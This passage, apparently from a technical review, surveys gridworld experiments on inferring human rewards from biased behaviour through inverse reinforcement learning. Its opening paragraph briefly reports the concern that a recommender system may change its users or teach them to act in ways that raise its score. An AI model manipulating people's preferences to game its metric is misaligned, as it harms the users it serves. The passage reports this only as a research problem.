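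Even a visible change in behaviour has more than one explanation. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), it is hard to know whether a recommender that keeps learning has learned more about its users, changed them, or taught them to act in ways that raise its score. The paper holds that solutions depend on knowing people's meta-preferences, or what they want their own preferences to be like. Learning meta-preferences from behaviour would require another assumption about how they lead to actions.

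## What gridworld experiments show

The theorems about wrong models mostly describe the worst case over all possible rewards and biases. To measure the errors in more ordinary cases, researchers run IRL on simulated people in gridworlds, small maps of cells in which an agent moves one step at a time. The researchers choose both the reward and the bias, so they can compare the reward that IRL infers with the true one.

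In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people instead of recruiting them because real people have a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists have yet to discover, and an experimenter cannot tell a volunteer to have only one. The experimenter also cannot observe a volunteer's reward directly. Asking for it would not solve the problem, because interpreting the answer requires assumptions about the biases that affect what people say.

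On a map with a few hundred cells, a computer can also calculate exactly the best policy, the value of every state and often the whole feasible set. If the inferred reward is wrong, the experimenter can rule out poor approximation as the cause. Grids are also useful for checking approximations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a map in which the learner knows nearly every reward but not that of one tile. The method's probability distribution for that tile closely matched a reference distribution obtained by sampling from the exact distribution.

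### How a test works

A typical test has four steps:

1. The experimenter draws a map with walls, rewards and perhaps some chance of slipping.
2. A program computes how a person with a particular bias would act under the true reward.
3. An IRL algorithm receives the resulting policy, or paths sampled from it, and infers a reward using some behavioural model.
4. The experimenter compares the inferred reward with the true one.

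Experimenters can compare the inferred reward with the true reward in several ways. Reward error is the distance between the two sets of numbers. Regret is the true reward that a machine loses by planning with the inferred reward. Experimenters can measure regret on the original map or on a changed one, for example after moving the walls.

Low regret in the environment where the algorithm learned the reward is weak evidence that it has identified the true one. In the corridor, an incorrect reward could make always moving right optimal but still lead to the wrong behaviour once a wall separated B from C.

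A large reward error can also be misleading. The two columns of rewards for the 80% walker differ by as much as 10 units in a single entry, yet they rank all policies in the same order. Hong and colleagues still chose to measure reward error because an inferred reward is meant for environments that nobody has specified yet, and in some of them small errors cause large losses. Villin and colleagues report both reward error and worst-case loss for their 2026 mazes.

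### Giving in to donuts

In an early experiment of this kind, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated an observer watching someone walk through a small town to find a place to eat. The town had two branches of a donut store, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. The observer considered three kinds of planner. One does not discount the future. The other two discount hyperbolically, multiplying a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). Of these two, the "naive" planner expects to stick to its plan, while the "sophisticated" one foresees its own changes of mind.

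In one scene, Alice passes up the nearest donut store and heads for the café, but on the way she goes into a second donut store. If she knows the town and the two stores are equally good, no rational preference explains this path. If she preferred donuts, she would have gone to the nearer store, and if she preferred the café, she would have walked past the second one.

A naive planner might take this path. Suppose k = 1, donuts are worth 6 to Alice, the nearer branch is three steps away and the café is six. At the start, donuts are worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the café is worth a seventh of its full value, so she sets off for the café if its full value is above 10.5. Three steps later, the second branch is one step away and the café is three. Donuts are now worth 6/2 = 3 and the café a quarter of its full value, so she gives in if its full value is below 12. If her choices contain no noise, her path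 implies that the café's full value is between 10.5 and 12.

The observer that Evans and colleagues built similarly concluded that either Alice's choices were very noisy, or she was naive and liked the café slightly better than donuts. It jointly inferred her preferences, her beliefs about which places were open, how strongly she discounted the future, and her noise level, starting from uniform priors over limited ranges.

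In another test, the observer saw someone choose donuts in two episodes out of three. In the third, the person took a long detour around the tempting donut store to reach the café. The observer assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. The 0.59 rises if the prior assigns a lower probability to high noise.

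Evans and colleagues had no real preference to compare this with, so they asked 50 people to judge the same three episodes, and 54% chose the café. When they asked other people to explain single episodes in their own words, the explanations included temptation, false beliefs (such as not knowing that the noodle shop was closed) and a liking for one donut branch over the other. The program's three most plausible explanations were also the three most common human ones. This agreement is evidence that the program's reasoning about others somewhat resembles people's, but weaker evidence that either is right, since people could share a mistaken assumption. Evans and colleagues call finding a better standard a priority.

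They also did not work out which combinations of reward and bias would remain possible with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that earlier work on hyperbolic discounting in general did not do this either. For people who share a reward but discount exponentially with different, unknown discount factors, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports that both the reward and the discount factors are identifiable in many applications.

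### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues told their observer which biases to consider. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the bias instead. Their random 14 × 14 grids had seven rewarding or penalising squares, and moves sometimes went sideways. They simulated twelve kinds of person, six without Boltzmann noise and the same six with it: optimal, naive, sophisticated, myopic (planning only a few steps ahead), and overconfident or underconfident about where a move would lead.

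The planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate the steps of value iteration. Because it is differentiable, the same training procedure can adjust either the planner, to fit known rewards and policies, or the rewards, to fit a known planner and policies. One method learned the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. A second method, which had no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 biased policies.

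The table shows what share of the attainable reward a machine earned when it used the inferred reward to plan on the same map. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal person's actions on new maps with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Average over all twelve people | Optimal person | Boltzmann person | Actions predicted on new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
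| Network, assumes optimal behaviour | 67% | 87% | 9% | 61% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 80% | 74% | 91% | 60% |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% | 62% |
| Network, learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 89% | 91% | 64% |
| Network, learns both from scratch | 3% | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal behaviour | 72% | 98% | 9% | 26% |

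On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming a fixed model with the same network. But when the person was optimal, an exact planner earned 98%, about ten points more than any of the networks. Shah and colleagues concluded that replacing exact planning with a network hurt performance much more than learning the bias helped. For noisy people, however, the exact planner did no better than the network that assumed optimal behaviour.

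The network that learned everything from scratch predicted actions best but obtained almost no reward. The exact planner predicted worst and, for the optimal person, obtained the most reward. Ties between equally good actions make prediction harder on these maps and lower all the figures in the last column, but they do not explain why the ranking by prediction is the reverse of the ranking by reward. Without an optimal starting point, the network can settle on a strange planner and a strange reward that together fit the behaviour, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners. Starting from an optimal planner builds in the assumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want.

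Even the high scores require little knowledge of the reward. The assumption of optimal behaviour worked about as well for the noise-free hyperbolic discounters and overconfident people (86–88%) as for people who really were optimal. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because the biased people still end up at the best square. A machine that knows where that square is can go there, stay, and earn nearly all the available reward, even if it is wrong about the other six.

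### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Later work overturned part of the 2019 result. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reran the benchmark with a network that learns from examples to turn a policy directly into a map of rewards, without modeling planning. Over 30 trials, it earned close to the maximum reward for all twelve kinds of people and did at least as well as the older method that learns from known rewards. The difficulty in 2019 therefore seems to have come from learning a planner and then inverting it, not from a lack of information in the policies.

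The same approach works when the demonstrator isn't attempting the task. In a robotics simulator, the demonstrator's arm reached towards a target but never picked anything up. A machine that had to move an object closed 82% of the distance to the goal using the reward inferred from these gestures, compared with 90% for a machine trained on the true reward.

However, the method needs many examples of behaviour with known rewards, and the people it later observes must behave in the same way as those in the examples. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and under technical conditions on the network, the inferred reward converges to the average of the rewards that could lie behind the observed behaviour, weighted by their probability in the training data. If two rewards produce the same policy, the method returns a mixture of them rather than determining which is true. In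 the benchmark, the experimenters drew the training and test rewards from the same source, so the resulting prior was correct. To get such a prior for real people, someone would first have to find out what many of them want.

### When a bias helps the observer

If the observer knows a person's bias, the bias can make the reward easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated eight departures from rational planning, each of which changes one part of the value calculation. For example, some simulated people were short-sighted, some were too optimistic about chance events, and some overestimated their control over those events.

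One of their environments was a 5 × 5 icy grid with two reward cells, each worth between 0 and 4, and a hole with a penalty of 10. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise sideways. There were 25 possible rewards. The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward. It is zero for an observer who is certain of the true reward, and log 25, or about 3.2, for one who considers all 25 equally likely.

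Suppose one cell is worth 4 and the observer wants to know whether the other is worth 1 or 0. From certain starting points, a rational person always walks around the hole to the larger reward, which reveals nothing about the smaller one. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so the observer can learn its value from a single walk.

Similar effects appeared in 20 random environments with ten states each. After 30 observed steps, seven of the eight biases, each at its most favourable strength, revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did, provided the observer knew the bias exactly. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. At many other strengths, the biases made inference worse. In a driving simulator with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing about their reward.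 The log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for complete ignorance. It was 0.690 for drivers who planned only three steps ahead.

An observer who attributed the biases to Boltzmann noise did far worse, and often would have done better to keep the prior and ignore the behaviour. On the icy grid, a myopic person may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. The observer takes this as evidence that the larger reward isn't much larger, and becomes more confident in this false conclusion each time the person repeats the walk.

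In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. So did an observer who confused two forms of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon. Skalse and Abate's theorems about errors in the discount factor don't rule this out, because the observer here had to choose among only a few dozen rewards, each defined by two or three numbers.

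### How the error grows

Chan and colleagues compared right and wrong kinds of model, while Hong and colleagues varied how wrong the model was, to test their theorem that a more accurate model of the person leads to a more accurate inferred reward. They used three 8 × 4 grids, each with a goal, some lava and a waypoint. The lava and the waypoint both trapped the person, the lava with no reward and the waypoint with a reward of 1. The waypoint was closer and safer to reach than the goal, which had a reward of 3 that the observer did not know. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and the true discount factor was 0.98.

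The observer assumed that the person was noisily optimal, knew the chance of slipping, and had the true discount factor. The simulated person either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too much. A person who underestimates slipping walks past the lava to the goal more often, which makes the goal look more valuable than it is. The goal looks less valuable than it is when the person discounts too much, because they stop at the waypoint more often.

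For both biases and on all three maps, the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly but less than proportionally with the KL divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour. Small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. On one map, a given mistake about slipping caused a larger error in the reward than on the others, but it also changed the person's behaviour more, so the divergence predicted the error in the reward better than the size of the mistake did.

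These results do not show how well an observer would infer a less restricted reward. The only unknown was the goal's value, which the observer knew to be between 1 and 4, so the error could not exceed 2. The observer also knew the positions of the goal, the waypoint and the lava, and the waypoint's reward, which fixed the scale. The experiments, like the theorem, therefore assume that the reward is identifiable. Hong and colleagues regard identifiability as a separate question.

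### People who miss something

Two more recent grid studies concern people who plan well but know only part of the map. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the map is a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knows about one portal and moves as if the others did not exist. The method keeps every reward under which no demonstrator loses more than a stated amount. From these, it picks the one that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy.

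The study scored the truly best behaviour by the inferred reward and measured how far it fell short of the highest possible score. With a method that allowed for people's ignorance of shortcuts, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. With a maximum entropy method, it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits one reward to the pooled behaviour of people who ignore most of the shortcuts.

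Even a reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, because it makes every policy optimal. The method excludes this case by preferring rewards that separate the demonstrators from the baseline, but a low shortfall still doesn't establish that the inferred reward ranks other policies correctly. The analyst also has to state an upper bound on each demonstrator's loss, which may be unknown in practice.

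Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, reversed the usual problem by taking the reward as known and inferring the bias. Their simulated drivers cross a grid with icy patches, traffic cones and parked cars, and plan as if the objects they don't attend to weren't there. The researchers gave 1,000 drivers different tendencies to notice each kind of object, then tried to recover these tendencies from 125 drives per driver.

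The experiments recovered biases in attention to ice and cones well, but not biases in attention to parked cars. A driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and the drive ends, while hitting a cone loses only 10. In the model, people pay attention to whatever matters for their plans. The large penalty makes this outweigh a mild habit of overlooking cars, so the habit barely affects their behaviour. The biases that would do the most harm if people acted on them may therefore be the hardest to infer.

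Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who overlooks ice by inferring that the driver likes ice. They let the algorithm fit a bonus for driving on ice, the noise level and the discount factor. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly crossed only the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The poor fit shows that something is wrong with the model, but the error was detectable only because the bonuses were so limited. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, a reward that could vary with every cell and action could have matched the driver's average choices in each cell as closely as desired.

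### From simulated people to real ones

In all these grids, the person and the observer agree on what the states are. Outside them, an observer has to decide what to include in the description of each state. Someone may take the long way home for the view, but if the observer's map records only streets and distances, the inferred reward for locations will not include the view, however careful the inference. Simulations that use the same map to produce and interpret the behaviour cannot detect this kind of error.

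The number of unknowns also affects how informative the scores are. Hong and colleagues measured the error in the reward itself, but they had only one unknown to infer. Shah and colleagues allowed a separate reward in each of 196 cells. They judged the result mainly by the reward earned on the same map, where knowing the best square is nearly enough to score well. Neither result shows that IRL can recover a detailed reward from biased behaviour.

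Hong and colleagues did collect data from people, but in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was a single number, the pad's horizontal position. Ten people played, and the researchers trained a network to imitate their combined play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position shrank as the observer's model of the player moved from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. Because the final model was the imitation, the experiment doesn't show how accurate the inference would be if a model's designers had to guess how people play.

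When experimenters study real people without setting their goals, they usually have no true reward to compare the inferred one with. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) studied participants in two simulated road tasks, using a model that lets the number of steps people plan ahead vary with the situation. The model matched their behaviour in new episodes more closely than a standard method did, and its estimates of how far they look ahead correlated with separate psychological measures. Those measures are independent evidence about how the participants plan, but the model's account of what they want was tested only by how well it imitated them. A model can pass that test with a wrong reward. In Shah and colleagues' grids, the network that best predicted people's actions had inferred a nearly worthless reward.
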